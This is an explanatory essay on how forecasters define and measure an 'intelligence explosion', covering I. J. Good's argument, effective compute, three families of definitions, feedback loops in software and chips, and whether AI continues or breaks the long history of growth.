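# What an intelligence explosion is and how forecasters define and measure it

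## The original idea and the background it needs

An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in machine intelligence. Most writers who use the term expect AI systems to cause it by helping build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. It now appears in interviews with company heads, in policy papers and in forecasts, often with different meanings.

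In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk soon said much the same (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). According to the same article, the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement. A newsletter, *Monday AI Radar 12*, argued that the intelligence explosion "has begun", since AI is meaningfully speeding up its own development. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) said that the gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for triggering an intelligence explosion. That month, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), gave a sceptic's view of the whole idea.

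Some of this disagreement is about facts, but probably not all of it. One reader may take the term to mean that AI now speeds up AI research, and another that years of progress will fit into months, so they can give opposite answers from the same evidence. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030, nobody can score the forecast later unless someone has first defined what would count as one. Forecasters call this operationalising the term, which means replacing a loose idea with a claim that people can check by observation.

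### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
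4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good did not spell out line 4. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this repetition is implicit in the original passage, and the conclusion depends on it. Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

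The idea had precedents before 1965. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, identify a related idea in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He supposed that machines below a critical size can only produce something simpler than themselves, while those above it can produce successors more complex than themselves, in a process that "can become explosive". Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, also wrote of a "critical size", below which a mechanical brain would probably not be much use. He thought that if this was right, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

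The step to line 3 is stronger than it may look. If machine A is the best that people can design, and A is a better designer than people are, then A's best design should beat A. But Good's definition compares the machine with any single person, whereas modern AI systems are built by teams, and the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. A machine that outdid each of them individually might still fall short of all of them working together, unless it were also very fast or very easy to copy.

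The larger gap is between lines 4 and 5. The premises allow outcomes other than the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, as line 4 requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If every redesign adds 10 points, ability rises without limit, but by the same amount at each step. "Explosion" starts to seem the right word only if the additions grow (10, then 20, then 40), and even then the rise would be slow if each machine took thirty years to design. So Good's argument leaves open how fast the process runs, how far it goes, and whether each step is easier or harder than the one before.

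Good made one guess about how difficult the steps would be. He thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. That would make it easy to go beyond human level, but Good gave no real support for the figure, and experience in other fields suggests otherwise. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour, because people find the easy improvements first. We would have to measure whether a growing workforce of AI researchers could outpace that effect, because the answer doesn't follow from Good's premises.

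In his 1959 text, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it came within a century at all. In the 1965 paper, he put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century at better than even. None was built by the end of the century, but that doesn't refute his argument, because its premises don't imply a date.

### How people build AI systems today

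Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly by reward and punishment. Both guesses were close to how developers now work. Systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are built around a neural network, which is a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer.

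To make an AI model, a developer needs computation, algorithms and data. Computation, which the industry calls compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. The algorithms are the methods for arranging the model's neural network and adjusting its weights. The data are text, computer code, images and worked examples by experts, along with a growing share of material that AI systems generate.

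Training sets the network's weights. The training program gives the network a passage of text, has it predict what comes next, and then shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics or programming, and the program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The largest training runs can take three months or more.

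The finished model is a file, and the developer can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, according to *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The ratio is loose because the computing power needed to run a model depends on how long it runs and what it does. Still, the chips that trained one model can then run a great many copies of it, whereas years of training a human scientist produce one scientist. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming AI systems that are expert at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's.

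Developing a model's successor takes a long stretch of trial and error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own practice, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up the machinery, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Most of the progress is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Because full-size trials are expensive, they usually test an idea on small models first and then extrapolate, but a trick that helps a small model may do little for a large one. Experiments also use chips that are needed for training runs and paying customers.

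AI systems already do part of this work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, though people still chose most of the goals. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends on how inefficient the starting program is. The comparison between the two models is more informative.

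An AI system could help improve its successors by designing better chips, finding cheaper ways to train, producing better training data, or rewriting the software that lets a model use tools. A better chip design has to wait for factories, often for years, but a better algorithm can be used almost at once, and the improved system can go straight back to research. This is the main reason Chan and colleagues focus on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and methods, without more or better chips.

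### Effective compute

A developer can get a more capable model by using more computation or by using the same computation better. Effective compute combines the two into one number, the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of computation. A year later it trains another with 300 units, and its researchers have found algorithms that need half as much computation to reach any given level of performance. Last year's algorithms would have needed 300 × 2 = 600 units to match the new training run, so effective compute has grown sixfold: threefold from chips and twofold from algorithms. If the company had bought no new chips, effective compute would have been 100 × 2 = 200 units. In a software intelligence explosion, only the algorithmic factor grows.

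Effective compute measures the input to a model as the amount of compute it would have taken with last year's algorithms. A sixfold increase does not make the model six times as intelligent, because how much ability the extra input adds is a separate question.

The same multiplication gives the size of an AI workforce. In one model that Ord examines, total AI labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research. But the equation doesn't represent any single AI system becoming more intelligent. Ord therefore says that this kind of model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

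### Four terms that writers run together

For forecasting, it is better to keep four terms separate. Many writers, including Hastings-Woodhouse, use "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for one event, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence.

Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems helping to make their successors. Ord uses the phrase for any degree of help, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon stop. In that sense it is plainly under way. Anthropic reserves the phrase for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". Both statements are true, which is a good reason to use the broad sense and state the degree of automation separately.

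An intelligence explosion is one possible result of using AI systems to do AI research. Even if they helped with every stage of the research, they could do no more than offset its growing difficulty, and progress would continue at the same pace as before.

Superintelligence is a level of ability far above that of people. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly matches human ability in many kinds of task. Machines could reach superintelligence without an explosion, by gradually overtaking people in one skill after another over decades. A very fast rise that began from a low level could also stop short of superintelligence.

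A singularity, in the mathematical sense, is a point at which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so the speed would pass any given finite number before the end of the fourth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, and the equation is useful only until then. Growth can also be extremely fast, and keep accelerating, without a singularity.

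Outside mathematics, "singularity" has a much looser meaning. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered superhuman intelligence its essence. Axios describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is only slightly more than Ord's broad sense of recursive self-improvement. If Altman and Musk used the word in Axios's sense, their remarks are compatible with Chan and colleagues' view that no intelligence explosion has started yet.

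### The four choices in any definition

Anyone who wants to forecast an intelligence explosion has to settle four things.

1. What grows. It could be the ability of the best AI system, the amount of research that AI systems do, effective compute, or the pace of technology in general. These can come apart. A company's AI workforce could grow a hundredfold through cheaper copies while its best model improved only slightly.
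2. Compared with what. Good's yardstick was the cleverest single person. Others are the combined effort of all human researchers, the pace of AI progress in earlier years, and the pace it would have had without AI's help. The last of these is the hardest to use, because nobody can observe it directly.
3. How fast. Good gave no figure. Chan and colleagues speak of years of advances in months or less. A usable threshold needs both an amount and a period, since a tenfold rise within a year and a tenfold rise over ten years are very different events. It should also state how long the pace must last, or a single good month might count.
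4. From what cause. If a developer buys ten times as many chips, its models may improve as sharply as they would if AI systems had found better algorithms. Good had in mind machines designing machines, and a definition that keeps this condition would not count the first case. A forecaster who keeps it must also say what evidence would show that AI's own work produced the rise.

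## Choosing a definition

Most published definitions of an intelligence explosion are specific about one of these four choices and vague about the others. They fall into three families, which have no standard names. Influx definitions start from what grows, and count any very fast addition of machine intelligence to the world's supply, whatever the cause. Feedback definitions start from the cause, and require AI to improve AI, which then improves AI again. Compression definitions start from the speed, and require years of AI progress to happen in months. A large enough event would satisfy all three definitions. Forecasters argue about smaller or stranger events, which would not satisfy all three.

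### Influx

The best argument for an influx definition is that the total amount of thinking matters more than its origin. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that human research effort was growing about 4% a year, and that the research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year even if AI did not improve itself. The number of chips available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better methods were increasing the work each chip could do at a given level of ability about tenfold a year.

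Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI systems do 1. At those growth rates, the total rises from 101 to 129 in the first year and to about 733 in the second. A chemist or a general would have good reason to care about the second-year increase, whether it came from new data centres or from algorithms that an AI had found.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a purer example, a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In the model, computers run copies of scanned human brains, so people can get skilled labour by buying computers, and the world economy's doubling time falls to months. Hanson didn't try to model a mind smarter than any existing person, or one that could invent still smarter minds. Under an influx definition, this future would count as an explosion, but Yudkowsky wouldn't call it one because he treats Good's idea as a different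 thesis from a general economic speed-up.

Influx definitions have two weaknesses. First, a growth rate alone is far too easy to meet. If the supply of machine intelligence grows 25-fold a year from almost nothing, it passes any ordinary threshold long before most people notice. A usable definition has to compare the added intelligence with the total supply of human and machine intelligence. Second, adding up work treats it as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. This is close to Ord's reason for calling growth in efficiency alone a "labour explosion".

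### Feedback

Feedback definitions come directly from Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes Good's recursive mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", leaving open whether the machines also become faster and whether their intelligence grows toward infinity. In a later reply to critics, he defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, belongs to the same tradition.

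Yudkowsky tries to quantify the mechanism as the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system does some thinking, and its owners or the system itself use that thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which yield more thinking. The return is the amount of thinking gained per unit reinvested. Chalmers proposed a condition called the proportionality thesis, under which any increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

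Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to give the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on the return, which is k in this example.

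He doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI, only as a simple process to start from. By analogy with k, he sketches three outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each improvement buys a smaller one, and progress peters out.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI adds gradually to economic growth, much as earlier technologies did.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, so an AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

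The argument for defining an intelligence explosion by its cause is that knowing the cause helps a forecaster predict what is likely to happen next. A rise that depends on buying more chips should slow when the money runs out, whereas a strong enough feedback loop can continue on existing chips. Researchers can also look for the mechanism in small experiments, years before any dramatic change.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, distinguishes a better AI system from a better improver, meaning a better way of producing the next system. It describes a test of MetaRSI-v1, a system that revises AI agents and also its own method of revising them. Two runs began from the same agent with the same budget. With the revised method, the second round added 7.2 points to the score, against 4.9 with the old method. After five rounds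 the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This is evidence of a better improver, but the gains shrank from round to round in both runs, which looks more like a fizzle, in Yudkowsky's terms, than an explosion. Liu and colleagues say that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

The weakness of a pure feedback definition is that it doesn't specify a speed. A loop that takes a decade per cycle satisfies it as well as one that takes a week. Chalmers addresses this with the word "rapid", and Yudkowsky by requiring growth that seems fast relative to human experience, but neither gives a number.

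### Compression

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a sharp speed-up in AI progress, driven by AI itself, in which advances that "would otherwise take years" happen in months or less. They contrast this with the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Such a varied group can probably agree more easily on a definition that doesn't specify a growth equation.

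The best reason to define the event by its speed is that people and institutions don't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Their example concerns technology in general, but the same problem would apply to AI. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a regulator who needed six months to test a model and write a rule would miss about five years' worth of progress at today's pace.

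The definition is loose in three ways. First, it doesn't specify how many years of progress must happen in how many months. Two years of progress in eleven months is just over twice the usual pace, while ten years in one month is 120 times that pace, yet both fit the definition. Second, the word "otherwise" means that progress is compared with the pace without AI's help, which can't be observed. Third, the definition doesn't specify a unit of progress. In their supplementary material, Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh doing old tasks more cheaply against doing new ones, and they leave a precise operationalisation to future work.

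Their definition requires AI to drive the acceleration, so it isn't purely about speed either. A note adds that, for the software-driven kind, AI systems must be able to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. The software-driven version therefore combines compression and feedback.

### Leaving the threshold open

Some writers define an intelligence explosion without specifying exactly how fast progress must be. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the term for a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress becomes very fast. It calls any exact threshold for that speed "ultimately fairly arbitrary".

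By one rough calculation, AI progress might eventually reach a ceiling of 100 times its recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. Setting the threshold for an intelligence explosion at 3, 10 or 30 times the recent pace would be equally easy to defend, because the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

They also allow an explosion without continuing acceleration, which some other writers treat as essential. By acceleration they mean that each step in capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the step before. If AI replaced human researchers and progress became much faster, but then stayed at its new pace, they would still call that an intelligence explosion.

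Yudkowsky also warns that a definition can build a false theory into the question. Early scientists would have done this if they had defined fire as the release of phlogiston. It was wiser to point at the hot, bright stuff coming off the burning sticks and ask what it was. Similarly, a narrow definition of self-improvement might exclude a program that rewrote itself for a week and came out with powerful new technology.

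This advice is good for someone studying the mechanism but of little help to someone who has to settle a bet or trigger a policy, because two people can look at the same rise and disagree about whether it counts as an intelligence explosion. An arbitrary threshold is acceptable for that purpose as long as everyone knows it in advance.

### Three types of explosion and their delays

Davidson and colleagues' larger contribution is to divide the feedback loop into separate loops according to what AI improves. Each loop has its own delay, which strongly affects how sudden an explosion could be.

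In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other methods. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though developers can improve a finished model much faster. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips by doing the research of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines used to make them. Factories can start on a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that replacing the existing stock of chips takes roughly a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the quantity of chips by doing all the physical work, from mining the materials to building and running the factories. Building a new factory takes years.

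The authors expect AI to automate the loops in that order. They expect software to come first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the data on how their staff do it. Earlier loops would probably keep running when later ones began, so the three types of explosion are cumulative.

| Type of explosion | What AI must improve | Main delays | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Rough room for growth in effective compute |
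|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months to train a model, less for changes to a finished one | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Also months to refit factories and many months to make new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Also years to build factories | 90% | 10²³-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

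Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and the chances do not account for human obstacles such as regulation or war. The chances rise down the table because each type adds another loop to the ones above it. The delays get longer too, so the explosion most likely to accelerate is also likely to be the least sudden. Adding a loop does not itself slow progress. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, a software explosion comes first, and the longer delays matter mainly when the software loop is too weak.

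The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a fast takeoff as one that goes from human-level intelligence to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues think this very unlikely, because training takes months and the supply of chips is limited.

In the "gradual" scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. Effective compute doubles in months or less only later. A full-stack explosion could therefore look like ordinary progress for its first years. Someone using a feedback definition might say it had begun years before someone using a compression definition could.

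### Four test cases

The families are easiest to compare on examples where they might disagree. Each family first needs a definite test:

- **Influx:** AI at least doubles the world's total research effort, human and machine together, within a year.
- **Feedback:** AI systems produce better AI systems, which produce better ones again, and the process continues without a growing contribution from people.
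- **Compression:** AI causes at least two years' worth of AI progress, at the earlier pace, to happen within six months.

The numbers are only for illustration. Suppose also that AI systems do 20 units of research at the start and people do 100.

| Case | Influx | Feedback | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single tenfold speed-up that then holds steady | Yes | Depends on what keeps the pace up | Yes |
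| A feedback loop that compounds over fifty years | No | Yes, unless it must also be fast | No |
| A flood of AI workers from new data centres, with no self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| A loop that accelerates and stops after one year | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it gets fast enough |

In the **steady tenfold speed-up**, six months bring five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the case passes the compression test. It also passes the influx test, since AI systems become better and cheaper to run at the same rate. Whether it passes the feedback test depends on what sustains the pace, which a graph of progress would not show. AI may have made human researchers ten times as productive once, with growing staffs and budgets keeping progress going since. Or AI systems may now do all the research, with their growing ability exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of the work. Only the second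 version has a self-sustaining loop, and Davidson and colleagues would accept it as an explosion. A definition that requires progress to keep accelerating would exclude both. The result is uncertain even under Chan and colleagues' definition, because a constant pace might not meet their extra condition for a software-driven explosion.

Suppose every AI system takes five years to design a successor twice as capable as itself. After ten generations, the latest system is 1,024 times as capable as the first, but capability has grown only about 15% a year. That growth never comes near the influx or compression thresholds. The case still counts as an intelligence explosion under a definition based on the mechanism alone, and some writers accept that result. Tyler, in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, takes "explosion" to mean exponential growth from a chain reaction, and argues that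 one is already under way in the combined system of people and machines. The word "rapid" in Chalmers's definition would exclude the case, and Yudkowsky would more naturally call it combustion. A thousandfold rise over fifty years would still transform the world, but most people who fear or hope for an intelligence explosion have something faster in mind.

Suppose that new data centres multiply the number of AI workers by ten in a year, with no change in the model they run, and that none of them works on AI. Machine research rises from 20 units to 200, which raises the world's total from 120 to about 300 and passes the influx test. There is no feedback, and AI progress hasn't sped up. If AI systems had started with 1 unit instead of 20, the same tenfold rise would have added less than a tenth to the total and failed the test.

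But other fields might speed up a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse work out a conservative scenario for the decade after AI research effort matches that of humans. Training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but each year the number of chips for running models doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows fivefold. In their simple model, which ignores delays from physical experiments, this produces more than three centuries' worth of technological progress in ten years. A definition based only on AI progress would exclude all of this. In practice, a company with that many AI workers would probably have some of them work on AI, which would turn this example into one of the others.

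Suppose a feedback loop raises the pace of AI progress to 2, 4, 8 and 16 times its old level in four successive quarters, after which the pace returns to normal. The year brings 7.5 years' worth of progress at the old pace, six of them in the last six months. This case passes all three tests. If the loop instead raised the pace gradually to twice its old level by the fourth quarter, the year would bring only about 1.6 years' worth, and the case would fail the compression test even though the feedback was real.

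A feedback loop that eventually stops can still count as an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues note that the returns to research must eventually fall too low to sustain acceleration, since AI will run into computational and physical limits. Nothing could therefore satisfy a definition that required an explosion that never stopped. The relevant question is how far the loop goes before it stops. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, a software explosion slows after effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. More growth would follow once AI had also taken over work on chips. A forecaster would need to decide whether the first burst is enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

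This differs from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a flash of improvement that slows as soon as it begins. In that case, each generation of AI researchers improves its successor by less than the previous generation did, so the feedback produces no acceleration after the initial jump.

### Which definition suits which purpose

For safety planning, compression is the most useful idea, because planners need to know how much time they will have to notice a problem and act. Chan and colleagues' proposal to limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period also needs a measure of pace. But nobody can show that two years of progress took six months until those six months have passed, so planners should watch for feedback too. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of research contributions that come from AI systems, as well as the pace of improvement in algorithms.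 Which feedback loop is running also matters, because a software explosion could happen inside one company, whereas a full-stack explosion would draw in chipmakers and heavy industry in many countries. A compression definition's main omission is the flood of workers, which could upset labour markets or the military balance without any change in the pace of AI progress.

A policy trigger needs a more exact definition than "very fast". *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for a month once AI passes a specific, verifiable threshold, and use the month to hold an international convention. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had crossed it. The pause is meant to come before the risks become catastrophic but late enough for advanced AI to help with the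 deliberation.

The influx definition will usually suit economists better, because wages and output depend on how much work machines can do and at what cost, regardless of what drives the increase. Some forecasters go further and define the explosion by economic output. But a measure of quantity may miss a change in quality, such as one system solving a problem that a million weaker copies could not. It also doesn't indicate whether the growth will last. Modelling that requires the feedback definition, which includes returns and cycle times.

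For a forecasting question, I would start from the compression definition and replace its loose words with a named measure of AI progress, an earlier period for comparison, a multiple of that period's pace, and a minimum duration. I would ask about the cause separately. If the single question is whether AI caused progress to become five times as fast, one forecaster may answer no because progress was slower than that, and another because new chips explained the increase. With two questions, the one about pace can be resolved with public data even if the cause is still disputed.

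## Separating it from human augmentation and the growth of culture

People were getting better at solving problems long before computers existed. Human brains are probably no better than they were when farming began, but people now have writing, schools, laboratories and eight billion other people to learn from. AI may be the latest addition to that list, in which case the intelligence explosion began thousands of years ago and it makes little sense to ask when it will start. Or AI may be different enough to change the pattern of growth. Forecasters have to take a position on this because it determines how much growth they count as ordinary.

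### The case for continuity

Tyler thinks Good put the start of the intelligence explosion in the wrong place. Tyler argues that an explosion needs an intelligent system that can modify itself, not necessarily an ultraintelligent machine, and that people and their machines already form such a system. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and software now does much of the programming work that people once did by hand. One objection is that people still design the machines, and people aren't getting cleverer. Tyler replies that networks of people and machines design them, and that both the machines and the networks keep improving.

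He also doesn't expect a jump when people stop being involved. Programmers would check machine-written code less and less often as they came to trust it, so their role would shrink gradually. Recent evidence fits this sequence, though the change has been quick. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

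Half a century earlier, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart had proposed speeding up the combined system on purpose. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) listed four means by which a culture extends what a person can do: artifacts, language, methods and training. He thought native intelligence was unlikely to be the limit, and that better means could bring gains comparable to those in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats. He planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the extra ability to pursue the next ones. He therefore recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers, since later systems would need their work. According to *Historic Firsts*, an account by the Doug Engelbart Institute, he made his own research team the first test case.

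This was a plan for recursive improvement with people in the loop, three years before Good's paper. It produced the computer mouse but no runaway growth. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Engelbart* that the mouse made people more productive without making them much better at producing further gains in productivity. Suppose that typing takes up a tenth of the work of designing a text editor, and that each new editor halves the time spent typing. The first improvement saves 5% of the original work and the next saves 2.5%. All the improvements together can never save more than a tenth, because the rest of the work is thinking, which the editor doesn't reduce.

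In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas present a broader version of the continuity view. They argue that earlier "intelligence explosions" created new social units of thought without changing the individual brain. Language allowed knowledge to build up over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it, an effect that the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Large language models, which learn from the written record, would be the next step in this process. Evans and colleagues say that the explosion is "already here" and expect further growth to come from mixed societies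 of people and AI agents.

Part of their evidence comes from earlier work, in which they found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, conduct something like a debate among several points of view as they work through a problem, and that strengthening this debate made the answers more accurate. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it has little bearing on whether AI will continue the historical pattern.

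The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture is the main source of human ability. He held that people outdo other animals largely because they learn a huge stock of methods from one another, and that larger and better-connected groups build up that stock faster. If so, population growth should itself have sped up the growth of technology.

### Two ways to read the long record

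In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested that idea against population estimates covering a million years. The reasoning is that more people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea once it exists, and better technology feeds more people. As Ord summarises the result, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population at the time. So when the population doubled, its growth rate doubled too, and the next doubling took about half as long. Solomonoff's ever-faster computers follow the same pattern, and on paper population growth like this also reaches infinity at a definite date.

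Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, recalls that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of population figures in 1960. It predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. The curve had stopped fitting the data decades earlier, because fertility fell as countries grew richer, and better technology no longer led to more people. In the United States, population growth dropped from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

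AI could repair the broken link, because output can buy chips, chips can run AI workers, and AI workers can produce ideas. On this reading, full automation would restore a feedback loop that operated for most of human history. I think this is the best argument for continuity, but it gives little reason to expect steady growth. Growth in the richest countries has been steady while that link was weakening, and it might not stay steady if the link came back.

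Where Kremer saw one accelerating curve, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, saw a few long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them. The version of his model that he prefers gives these periods, with the growth of animal brains added as a reference for the time before people:

| What was growing | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
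| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| World output under hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| World output under farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| World output under industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each period grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were as large as one of the earlier ones, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson puts the doubling time in days.

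A forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on these figures. They are extrapolated from three jumps, one of them from the growth of brains to the growth of an economy. The same method also gave 1976 and 1996 as possible start dates for the next period, and both had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. The industrial figure also fits recent data poorly. At the changeover in 2020, the model's growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output doubles about every 12½ years. In Roodman's data, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

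Hanson's account of how a jump begins is more useful. Economies always contain some activities that grow much faster than the whole, and almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one transforms the economy and raises overall growth to its own rate. Scientific journals might be an early sign of such a change. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. Rapid growth in AI is weak evidence of a new period because most fast-growing industries never start one, although a new period would probably look like a small, fast-growing industry at first.

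### The case for a break

Those who expect a break can accept nearly all of this history, but they point out that one part of the system, the human brain, never changed. Yudkowsky argues that people could not use the gains from farming, science or computers to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve their brains' basic methods. Writing gave the Sumerians better records, but their children still had the same kind of brain. By contrast, an AI system that finds a better way to train AI systems changes the system that will look for the next improvement. Tyler could answer that the whole network has always made the improvements, and that the network did change. But Engelbart's experience suggests that a part nobody can improve may limit what the rest can gain.

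AI also differs in that it can be copied. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, or about 6.8% a year. They estimate that if AI could do all AI research, the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand the automated workforce by the same factor in months or years. They base this on the price of running a model at a given level of ability, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a 100-fold gain would take between about eight months and two years. Some of the fall in price came from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

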